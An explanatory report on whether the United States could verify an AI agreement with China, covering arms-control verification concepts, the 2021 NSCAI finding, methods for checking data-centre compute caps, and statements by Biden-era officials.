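# US officials on whether an AI agreement with China could be verified

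## What verifying an AI agreement means, and who speaks for the United States

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and for several years their governments have talked, on and off, about jointly limiting some of its dangers. They have agreed on little. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Two months later, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents wanted a human involved before any major military operation, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed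 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Researchers have proposed agreements that go much further, such as a limit on the computing power used to train an AI model.

All of these raise the practical question of how the United States would know whether China was keeping a promise to limit or control some use of AI. American officials have given very different answers, and many who seem to be answering are instead discussing whether China deserves trust, or whether the United States should accept limits at all. Distinguishing these questions requires some terms, most of them from nuclear arms control.

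### The vocabulary of checking

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The Congressional Research Service, in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), divides the process into five parts. The treaty text sets out what each side may do. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts use the data to work out what the other side is doing. Political leaders then judge whether the other side is complying and, if it is not, decide how to respond. The Service calls the judging step "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Two officials who look at the same satellite photographs can therefore disagree about whether China is complying without either having the facts wrong.

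Most of the data in US–Soviet arms control came from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, used to watch another state without that state's help. The treaties never defined the term, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) pointed out, and neither side pressed for a definition. On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility that an agreement covers. A state can use its satellites without a treaty, but inspectors need the host's consent to enter, and they learn about only one place at one time. Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau under George W. Bush, complained to Arms Control Today of "oversold on-site inspection".

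A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or an exchange of information, lowers the risk that states will misread each other but does not limit what they can do. States do not intend to verify such measures, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford.

No treaty guarantees that cheating will be detected. In the 1970s, Washington called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Reagan officials thought this too lax because the Soviet Union might also cheat in ways that had no military effect but did political harm. They asked for "effective" verification, which would catch those violations too. The Congressional Research Service found that the two standards were much alike in practice. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control,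 testified in 1988 that the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence". Rejecting an AI agreement because some cheating might go undetected therefore holds it to a stricter standard than the United States applied to missile treaties with the Soviet Union.

### What would reveal a breach

An agreement might first cap training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. China could break the cap by using a known data centre for a larger training job than it had declared, or by using a data centre that verifiers do not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its verification scheme on this distinction. Evidence of a false declaration would have to come from inside the data centre, through inspectors, instruments or staff willing to talk. Chip sales records,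 power use, satellite images or an informant might reveal a hidden site.

The cap's great advantage is that nearly all of this evidence concerns physical things. Chips need cooling plant and electricity, which leave traces much as missile silos did, but smaller sites leave fainter ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller data centres start to look like other buildings, and there are far more buildings to search. The paper also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Anyone trying to cheat would therefore do best to use small sites. *Verifying Restrictions on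 Frontier AI Research* (2026) is based on the same expectation, that verifiers would very likely know about the big clusters but might miss a small secret one.

So whether Washington could check the cap depends largely on how high it is set. Much of the equipment for confirming what declared data centres are doing does not exist yet, though Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors with enough access could often replace it. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

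A human-control commitment is a promise that people, not AI, will make certain military decisions, above all on the use of nuclear weapons. There is very little to photograph, because a command post where an officer decides looks the same from orbit as one where software decides. The two might even look the same to an inspector in the room. Herbert Lin of Stanford University explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code that runs on it, and that a determined adversary could disguise the code's purpose fairly easily. He concludes that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, or for any military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

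That conclusion is broader than Lin's argument supports. Code is an obstacle to verifying promises about what software does, but a compute cap limits how much hardware a country runs and for how long, and verifiers can learn something about that without reading code. Lin's argument is hard to answer, though, when applied to a commitment to keep humans in control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly contrasts arms control, where experts can validate physical measurements against objective standards, with AI systems, for which no comparable method exists. Even Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about data centres, expect only "limited" verifiability for rules on AI-enabled weapons after five years of work.

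The wording of the promise also makes it hard to verify. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is "in the loop" when a weapon needs a human operator to select targets and authorise attacks on them. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellites and radars and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the president. The president still decides, which technically keeps the promise, but he knows only what the machine has told him. As of July 2026 the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions for the principle and were not discussing how to enforce it, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Shenzhen understanding did not obviously change this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance,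 and that they had not yet decided which operations count as major.

Realistically, a breach would come to light through a defector, a stolen manual, or an inquiry after a machine had made a terrible mistake. An article in War on the Rocks concedes that there would be no simple way to verify such commitments even if every nuclear state made one. They may still be useful. In May 2024, the State Department's Paul Dean asked China and Russia to match the American declaration on human control, calling it a "norm of responsible behaviour", according to The News International's report *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* (2024). He was asking for a public declaration, which can strengthen a norm even if it gives a verifier nothing to measure.

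A duty to report incidents is different again, because a country breaches it by saying nothing. To prove a breach, Washington would have to show that a serious incident took place, that the Chinese government knew about it, and that it did not report it. If a Chinese AI system attacked a foreign network, the victims would hold much of the evidence. If the system misbehaved inside a laboratory and the engineers shut it down, probably only an insider or intercepted communications would reveal it. If China reported nothing for a year, it could have had no incidents or concealed them. China would struggle to prove it had none, since, as Harack and colleagues observe, showing that something exists is far easier than showing that it does not.

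Verification also depends on whether an agreement creates a duty. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends hotlines that cover AI incidents, partly because governments can set them up without waiting for a treaty. If both sides may use a hotline but neither has to, neither breaks a promise by failing to call. An official's statement that "AI" can or cannot be verified is therefore not very informative unless the official names the promise.

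### Feasibility, distrust and the race

American objections to an AI agreement with China are mostly of three kinds, which speakers often mix. The feasibility argument is that nobody could check compliance, whatever China intended. The distrust argument is that China would break or exploit the agreement. The race argument is that the United States should keep its lead and accept no shared limits, even verifiable ones.

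Lin's argument is almost entirely about whether verification is feasible. It would apply to any nuclear-armed state and does not depend on China being unusually dishonest. It would not rule out an agreement by itself, because states sometimes sign agreements they cannot verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, was delayed for decades until the verification problem was solved. Harack and colleagues, who give both examples, expect states to want robust checks in any major AI agreement because a hidden breach could do them so much harm.

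Distrust can undermine an agreement even when compliance can be fully verified. According to the Congressional Research Service, many American analysts during the Cold War believed that the United States lacked the weapons or political will to respond even if it caught the Soviet Union cheating. They therefore considered the treaties a bad deal no matter how closely the United States monitored compliance.

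But distrust is also the main reason for wanting checks. The Reagan administration thought the Soviet Union cheated, demanded a stricter standard of verification, and in 1987 signed the INF Treaty, under which inspectors entered missile facilities in both countries. In 2002, by contrast, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads needed no detailed verification because each side had already announced its cuts and so had no interest in evading the treaty. An official's statement that China cannot be trusted therefore does not show whether the official wants inspections or opposes a deal altogether.

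Verification is irrelevant to someone who holds the race argument, because they would reject even a perfectly inspected compute cap for binding American companies too. But officials can accept part of that argument and still support a limit. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also defended a shared limit on military AI, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

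A separate objection from these three is that inspections, which are usually mutual, can expose secrets as well as show compliance. Some critics of New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, worried that Russia would learn too much about American forces. An official could believe that China would comply and that inspectors could confirm it, but still not want Chinese inspectors in an American data centre.

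### Whose words count, and for what

The president decides whether the United States offers, accepts or leaves an agreement, although a formal treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26. Cabinet members speak for their departments and usually for the president, but they do not always agree. Bessent played down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions in that same interview.

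The Secretary of State is the cabinet member with a legal role in verification. *Verification of compliance*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to report to Congress on how far the parts of a concluded arms control agreement can be verified, and to assume that the other side could use any concealment the agreement does not expressly forbid. The section covers arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament agreements and does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether it would apply to an understanding like the one from Shenzhen. Congress also requires published judgments on whether other countries have kept existing agreements, and The Foreign Service Journal (2009) described the United States as the only government that produced them.

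White House staff may know what the president thinks better than any cabinet secretary, but their authority comes entirely from him and they rarely testify before Congress. Diplomats who do testify speak for the administration, normally from a prepared statement that other agencies have cleared, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime.

A single senator or representative has only one vote. If the United States makes or receives an arms control proposal, the chairs and senior minority members of the two foreign affairs committees can also require the Secretary of State to report on how far it could be verified. Congress sets policy only when it legislates. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, for example, it wrote that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

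The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000, advises Congress on China and does not make policy. Lawmakers can put its recommendations into bills, but no administration has to follow them. The same was true of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that reported in 2021.

The form of a statement also affects its strength as evidence of policy. A signed text is strongest because both governments have accepted the same words. Sworn testimony comes next, followed by a prepared speech, which colleagues have usually reviewed but whose speaker faces no penalty for overstating things. The Lima commitment is slightly weaker than a signed text because each government issued its own account of the meeting, but the accounts match closely. The White House wrote of "the need to maintain human control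 over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese version, which Lin quotes, differs mainly in adding "instead of AI".

An off-the-cuff remark is much weaker because its wording can be inconsistent, as Bessent's was in his interview. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). At another point he spoke only of a "major military operation". Only the first phrase clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. Until the two governments settle which they meant, nobody can say what would count as a violation.

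Briefings by unnamed officials rank last because no official has to stand by them, though they are sometimes the only account of what negotiators discussed. This ranking reflects how strong a statement is as evidence of policy, not how candid it is. A stray remark can show an official's reasoning better than a communiqué that several agencies have edited. A signed text that leaves out verification does not show whether the negotiators thought checks were impossible or unnecessary.

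## The 2021 finding that AI limits could not be checked, and how it stands now

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) advised the United States to stay out of any global ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could check whether other countries were complying. The advice appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report. The chapter does not discuss a cap on training compute, so its finding is narrower than the claim that no limit on AI can be verified. Since then, researchers have worked out in some detail how two rival governments might check what happens in data centres, but they are much less hopeful about checking weapons.

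### Why the commission opposed a ban

The commissioners thought autonomous weapons could be lawful. In their view, a human who authorises an attack on a target or group of targets remains accountable even if the weapon carries out the later steps by itself. Requiring a person to approve every step might even push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more unintended damage. A ban would therefore have deprived the United States of weapons that the commissioners considered legal and useful.

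The commissioners' first objection was that autonomous weapons were hard to define. States had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. American weapons had used some autonomous functions for more than eighty years, and the commissioners doubted that anyone could write a clear definition that did not cover too many of them.

Even with a definition, they judged that a ban would be impractical "because compliance could not be verified". Their technical reason is that one state cannot show another that a weapon is not autonomous, or that it lacks some capability, unless foreign inspectors can read the weapon's code at short notice. Their political reason is that states are unlikely to allow this, because showing the code would endanger the weapon's security. The argument does not depend on China cheating. The Pentagon would presumably be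 as unwilling as the Chinese military to hand over its code.

NSCAI also argued that commitments from countries such as Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". A ban would then mainly pressure countries that obey international law. It might also divide American allies, whose forces would find it harder to fight alongside the United States if they joined the ban and Washington did not. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commission argued that a treaty would deny the United States and its allies the benefit of these weapons and have no effect on their adversaries.

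The evidence for the distrust argument was fairly weak. The commissioners noted that neither Russia nor China had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria. China was exporting armed drones, including the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. A government that keeps its rules secret is harder to trust, but these examples concern how careful the two countries are with new weapons and don't show China breaking an arms control agreement.

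The argument that China can't be trusted depends largely on the argument that an agreement can't be verified. An empty promise is attractive only if the other side is unlikely to find out. Inspection would make such a promise riskier, even though it would not make China sincere.

The commission left open the possibility of regulating particular weapon technologies "when such an agreement could be verifiable", so it was not arguing only for a race.

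### What it recommended instead

NSCAI recommended five measures instead of a ban. It said the United States should declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to say the same. The United States should also discuss with both countries how AI might escalate a crisis, write standards for military AI with its allies, and fund research on keeping autonomous weapons from spreading and on ways to verify future agreements.

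The talks with Russia and China were meant to lead to confidence-building measures. The commissioners suggested an agreement on "autonomous incidents", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, that would set rules for military systems operating near each other. They also suggested software "tripwires" that would, in certain situations, stop a system from escalating a conflict until a human intervened.

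The commissioners acknowledged that nobody could verify a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but they recommended it anyway. They reasoned that a country has less reason to build a risky automated command system if it is confident that its rivals are not building one. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, but they were describing what game theorists call an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. An unverifiable promise is worthless in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but it can help in an assurance game by making each side somewhat less afraid.

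This may also explain why the commission accepted an unverifiable promise about nuclear command but rejected an unverifiable ban on autonomous weapons. It saw a military advantage in having the weapons even if rivals gave theirs up, a situation much closer to a real prisoner's dilemma. But a rival's nuclear pledge would not sway every leader. In a note, the commissioners conceded that some might automate a launch because they trust machines more than people to carry out the order.

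The nuclear pledge did come about, at least between Washington and Beijing. Camp and Bachman (2025) recount in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the United States made the commitment in 2022 in a joint document with Britain and France. Biden and Xi made their Lima statement two years later.

It is less clear what happened to NSCAI's request for research on verification. NSCAI wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to lead work on technology that could show a weapon was working as intended without exposing how it operates. Its example was a weapon that keeps authenticated records of its actions, which international inspectors could demand to spot-check if another country suspected a violation. Camp and Bachman mention no such research programme in their paper for Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department laboratory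 whose Cooperative Monitoring Center has experience with treaty verification. The omission is weak evidence that no programme existed, since their subject was diplomacy and weapons research is often secret.

### Five ways to check a data centre

The commission reasoned that only a weapon's code could reveal a breach. Verifiers of a compute cap can look for evidence elsewhere. Baker and colleagues split the task into four checks: that declared models were produced as claimed, that those models have the properties the rules require, that the known data centres did no additional work, and that there are no hidden ones. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if hidden sites are easy to build.

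Their study, a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

**Satellite and power data.** Satellites can show that a large site exists and how fast it is growing, and a country's investments in electricity supply roughly indicate how much computing it plans to do. Either government can collect this information today without the other's permission, except for readings from a meter inside the site. The main limitation is that a satellite cannot distinguish an illegal training run from a legal one, or from a chatbot answering millions of customers. Baker and colleagues therefore count satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could fill the gap, because hacking and intelligence operations can reveal important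 facts but are unlikely to give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres.

Each government could declare how many AI chips it has, where they are and what they are doing. Verifiers would try to match the chips to the declared work. If a country had bought 500,000 chips and could account for only 400,000, the other side would know roughly how much computing power was missing, but not where it was. Counting needs no new technology, but Harack and colleagues still list wider tracking of AI chips and chip-making equipment as something for governments to begin. It would require considerable access, because both governments would have to disclose chips that their militaries and intelligence agencies use, and verifiers would probably want production and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. A count could also miss gaming processors,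 the most powerful of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

**Checks built into chips or networks.** These could reveal most about what a data centre is actually doing. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme based on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data, which does not reveal the data but lets anyone who later receives it confirm that nobody has changed it. The procedure would work roughly like this:

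1. As a data centre runs a job, its hardware produces commitments to the code and data involved.
2. The operator later sends the real code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments and run the agreed tests on it.
4. Each government learns the result of the tests and sees none of the other's secrets.

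For a compute cap, the test could use the model's design and the amount of training data to calculate how many operations the training run needed.

The chips themselves could produce the commitments. Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the answer. New features would take longer, because a manufacturer would have to design them and produce the chips, and such chips would need several years to make up a meaningful share of the total. The other government would also worry about hidden functions, because nobody can fully examine the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

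Devices outside the chip avoid some of this. A network tap records the data that chips exchange, and a power meter shows whether a cluster used more electricity than its declared jobs should have needed. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, which looks like a best case. They also acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost, difficulty and time of deploying the network scheme at scale. Baker and colleagues expect both on-chip and off-chip checks to be open to circumvention until research has advanced substantially. Small jobs can also go undetected within a power meter's margin of error.

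Either approach requires access that any government would be reluctant to give a rival. China would have to let American experts examine the hardware in its data centres and then monitor it continuously, and the United States would have to give Chinese experts the same access.

Scher and Thiergart would use inspectors where the technology is missing, because inspections require no new invention. Inspectors can count chips, compare the equipment with the declaration, look at cabling and ask for records. But they can visit only the sites they know about, and chips look the same whatever they are calculating. To learn more, inspectors would have to see material that companies guard closely, including models worth billions of dollars. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that a later inspection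 reveals less. If a host refuses entry, verifiers can treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

**Interviews with staff.** A large AI project employs many people, and any of them might reveal a breach that no instrument could detect, such as a hidden site. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are relatively simple and fairly quick to set up. Their value depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Harack and colleagues would not base an agreement on this evidence alone. Both governments would have to let foreign officials question their engineers in private and protect anyone who talked. That protection would be hard to guarantee in China, where an engineer who reported a secret state project to Americans would take an enormous personal risk. An American engineer on a classified project might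 also face prison for talking.

### How big a breach would have to be

The author calculates below how much a cheater would need to hide, using assumed round numbers rather than measurements.

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and China wants to complete a run of that size in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the job needs around 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, China needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws 45 megawatts.

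| Run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Full cap, 90 days, one site | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| One-tenth of the cap, 90 days, one site | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| Full cap, 360 days, one site | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| Full cap, 90 days, five equal sites | 6,400 at each | 9 MW at each |
| Full cap, 90 days, chips four times as fast using twice the power | 8,000 | 23 MW |

The 45-megawatt site is well above Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt threshold for reliable detection by satellite, so China would be taking a serious risk by building it in secret. But the 4.5-megawatt site is well below the threshold, so if the agreement set its cap at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, satellites alone could not give much confidence that China was complying.

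Even the higher cap is less secure than it appears in the first row. China could spread the run over five sites of 9 megawatts each, and satellites might miss all of them. Splitting a run between distant data centres has usually been considered inefficient, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that it will become possible with little loss of efficiency, so they want verification to cover small data centres too. China could also do the full run at a single site just under 10 megawatts, which would take a little over 13 months.

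Chip counts would have to be extremely accurate to close this gap. A register that covered 99 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would leave out about 200,000, enough for six forbidden runs at once.

Declared sites pose a different problem because they could reach the cap between inspections. By early 2025, the largest AI projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Baker and colleagues. At the assumed speed, 100,000 chips would reach the cap in 29 days. Inspectors who visited twice a year could easily miss the run, so they would need records from between visits and some reason to trust them. This is the strongest argument for network taps and similar devices.

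Newer chips make a cheater's site harder to detect only to the extent that they do more work for the same electricity. If chips were four times as fast and used four times the power, a cheater would need only 8,000 of them. That many would be easier to smuggle or leave out of a declaration, but the site would still draw 45 megawatts and be as visible as before. If each chip used only twice the power, the site would draw 23 megawatts. Another improvement of the same size would cut that to about 11, barely above what satellites can reliably detect.

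Better algorithms are harder to deal with because they let the same amount of computing produce a more capable model. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the 3,200-chip run in the table produces what used to need 32,000 chips. China would still be complying with the 10²⁶ cap, but the cap would no longer prevent what it was supposed to prevent. Negotiators could lower it to 10²⁵, but inspectors would then have to look for sites of 4.5 megawatts. Harack and colleagues assume that such progress may be rapid. Baker and colleagues are less worried, and argued in 2025 that frontier development still needed thousands of chips despite the efficiency of models such as DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese system released that January. Both could be right, because the most advanced models may still need huge data centres while last year's dangerous capabilities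 come to need so few chips that the training can be hidden.

Washington could therefore have some confidence today that China was not secretly building one large site for a training run of about 10²⁶ operations. It could not yet be confident about several small sites, or about what China was doing at its large declared sites. That is a serious limitation, but a lesser one than the commission described in 2021, when it judged that states had no feasible way to check limits on weapons.

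### Why weapons are still harder

Military software leaves almost none of the physical evidence that makes it possible to check a cap on computing power. A drone is mobile, and the software that selects its targets may have needed very little computing to train. Baker and colleagues include limits on military models, such as restrictions on training with weapons data, among the rules their methods might verify. But they add that small-scale AI, which their methods do not necessarily cover, may often be enough for narrow military uses.

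Verifiers would also have to examine how a weapon behaves after training, and research on that started later. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrated on detecting unauthorised development and left unauthorised deployment, including the use of AI in nuclear systems, to future work. In 2025, Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" if governments adopted them immediately. They gave much the same reasons as the commission, that the technical problems are severe and that militaries will not want to reveal how their weapons work.

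The commission's own proposal for records that inspectors could spot-check has become somewhat more plausible. Cryptographic commitments could let a military prove, without publishing a drone's log, that it had not altered the log. It could then disclose only the entries that another country challenged. But the data-centre version of this scheme works because both sides inspect the hardware and then watch it continuously, which nobody can do with a drone on a battlefield. Inspectors would also need to know that they had seen every drone's log and that the military had not changed the software after they left. Even an accurate record of a human approving past strikes would not show that the weapon needs human approval for future ones.

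The commission's feasibility argument has therefore held up well for weapons, though it does not carry over to large training runs.

### Sandia's options for working with China

In April 2025 Camp and Bachman set out what the United States might still try with China after the change of administration. Their paper comes from a government-funded laboratory and lists options, so it is not a statement of American policy. It contains little about how to verify an agreement.

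The obstacles Camp and Bachman list are political. Competition between the two AI industries was intensifying, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 had made both sides less likely to accept measures that restrict their companies. China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, while the Trump administration was reviewing America's role in the UN and seemed unlikely to give an international body power over American firms. The Biden administration had also tied AI rules to democracy and human rights, whereas China emphasised each country's right to follow its own policies. They thought this disagreement might matter less under Trump, whose executive order on AI did not mention democracy or human rights.

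Their list of obstacles does not include verification. It would probably have come up quickly in any negotiation over a binding limit, but most of their options are much weaker than that.

Their first option is an official dialogue on military AI. In 2023 China declined to sign an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and they suggest that the two governments might get further by taking up one issue at a time, as they did with nuclear command. At a summit, Trump and Xi could announce something symbolic or start more detailed talks. If relations became too bad for either, the United States could work with Britain and Japan.

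The option most relevant to verification is to bring more engineers and scientists into unofficial talks. Diplomats call these Track 2 when only private experts take part and Track 1.5 when officials join them. At least eight such US–China dialogues on AI had taken place since 2022, mostly among people with foreign policy or military backgrounds. One, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, had been publishing a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is a modest step, but it addresses the commission's first objection to a ban, that states could not agree on definitions. Camp and Bachman want the national laboratories to host more technical meetings, and cite the Cooperative Monitoring Center's work with Russian scientists on arms control in the 1990s. Engineers from both countries could use such meetings to test a network tap or a power meter together long before their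 governments agreed on a limit.

Camp and Bachman recommend that official talks focus on military rather than commercial AI, because Trump did not want to burden American companies. However, verification is weakest for military software. A cap on large training runs would be far easier to check, but it would apply directly to the companies the administration wanted to protect.

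## The Biden administration, 2023 to January 2025

The Biden administration had three main exchanges with China on AI. At Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that experts from both countries would discuss the risks of AI. Officials held those talks in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

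None of these occasions gave the United States a way to check what China was doing. An agreement to hold talks hardly needs one, but the Lima statement was a promise about how China would run its nuclear forces, and the United States had only China's word for it. The officials who defended this approach mostly argued that talks and public promises were worth having even with a government that might break its promises, rather than claiming that China was trustworthy.

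### Biden's "trust but verify"

Biden said "trust but verify" at Woodside in response to a question about his new fentanyl agreement with Xi, not about AI. According to the White House transcript (2023), a Bloomberg reporter told him the agreement would need "a lot of trust and verification" and asked whether he trusted Xi. "'Trust but verify,' as the old saying goes," Biden replied. "That's where I am."

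The question moved from fentanyl to Xi's character, so Biden's answer plausibly covers both. He then talked about competition with China, the drug trade and his long acquaintance with Xi, who he said had "been straight" with him. He did not return to AI. The remark is therefore fair evidence of how Biden regarded Xi's promises in general, but it does not show that he wanted to verify an AI agreement. It expresses mild distrust, the kind that leads someone to ask for checks rather than refuse a deal.

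A fentanyl agreement was also much easier to check than an AI agreement. Biden said that China had greatly reduced direct shipments of the finished drug in 2019, and that the trade had since shifted to chemical ingredients and pill presses. The US government could see both the reduction and the shift. The two presidents had told their teams to keep coordinating on law enforcement "to make sure it works". On AI, Biden announced only that experts would meet to discuss "what's dangerous and what's acceptable".

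Before the summit there were rumours of a ban on AI in weapons, including nuclear warheads and drones (The Washington Times, 2023). Biden's team said afterwards that the leaders had only identified a need to address AI risks and shared a goal of improving safety. China had made no verifiable promise about AI.

### Norms for countries that might ignore them

On the day of the summit, Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, had to explain to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee how rules would help against a country that ignored them. In the hearing transcript, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), he told the chairman, Ben Cardin, that the United States should innovate faster than its rivals, use export controls to keep the most advanced chips from them, and build international norms for responsible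 behaviour.

Fick accepted much of the distrust argument. He did not expect China to follow the norms, and said the administration was under "no naive illusion" about that. He still wanted them because, if many countries accepted them, a government that refused would put itself outside the group, and the United States would have "the legitimacy and the moral authority to call them out".

He also accepted part of the race argument. He defended voluntary commitments by American AI companies partly because the United States was in a race and should not "hamstring" its own innovation. He used this argument to justify going easy on American companies, not to reject shared limits with China. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) similarly stressed that the two countries were in competition, though it also reported that they had agreed to AI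 talks.

When James Risch, the committee's senior Republican, doubted that China or Russia would follow any voluntary rule against its interests, Fick said that controlling access to AI was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". If North Korea could build nuclear weapons while poor, isolated and under sanctions, he said, developing sophisticated software would be "a lot easier than that".

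Fick was talking about stopping a country from acquiring a technology, which is a different task from checking whether it keeps a promise. Foreign governments knew about North Korea's nuclear programme for years, for example, and still failed to stop it. Fick's comparison therefore does not show that an AI agreement would be impossible to verify. That conclusion would also require software that is easy to develop to be easy to hide. He did not claim that, and it is doubtful for the largest models, which need tens of thousands of chips.

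Senator Robert Menendez asked about press reports that Biden and Xi would pledge to limit AI in nuclear weapons systems, and how the United States would enforce such a pledge once China had signed it. Fick called his question about inspection and enforcement "exactly the right one" and referred him to colleagues elsewhere in the State Department. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's published record lists written answers to three other senators, but none to Menendez.

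Fick told Menendez he wanted the talks anyway because communication was valuable in itself and did not amount to agreement or collaboration. He also pointed to the American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which China had not joined. He said it rested on the belief that "lethal systems of any kind" need a human in the loop. That rule would be far broader than the American pledge on nuclear weapons, and stricter than NSCAI had thought necessary in 2021. If American officials describe the principle so differently, it is harder to say what would count as a Chinese violation.

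The department's written answers deserve more weight than Fick's spoken ones because agencies normally approve written answers before submitting them. Cardin had asked why the United States joined China in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a British summit two weeks earlier, even though China was using facial recognition to repress Uyghurs and Tibetans. The department replied that Chinese support for a text that mentions human rights and transparency "helps align international norms with U.S. national interests". It added that communication with China could protect against expected and unexpected risks.

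That reply is a fairly weak defence of norms. Mass surveillance leaves plenty of evidence, unlike a nuclear command system, so Washington could already see China acting against a principle that China had endorsed. The endorsement gave American diplomats a text to cite, but the department did not claim that it would change China's behaviour.

Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a simpler case for engagement. She told the Financial Times in January 2024 that "we have to try to work" with Beijing and that "steps have been taken", without saying which. In these remarks, as quoted in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), she made none of the three arguments and did not mention verification. Axios judged that the two governments lacked even a basic understanding of each other's approaches to AI, which would have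 made it too early to negotiate anything detailed enough to inspect.

### What the arms-control officials wanted

Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, explained in an April 2024 interview why the administration was starting with political commitments, which are public promises without legal force. Asked whether there was a place for a legally binding agreement on military AI, she answered, "Eventually, yes" (*Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, Arms Control Today, 2024).

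Stewart worried most that a treaty would be out of date almost at once. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its lists of covered chemicals as new ones appear. But governments had not even agreed on what counts as AI in military use, she said, and they would have to do that before they could put it into a treaty.

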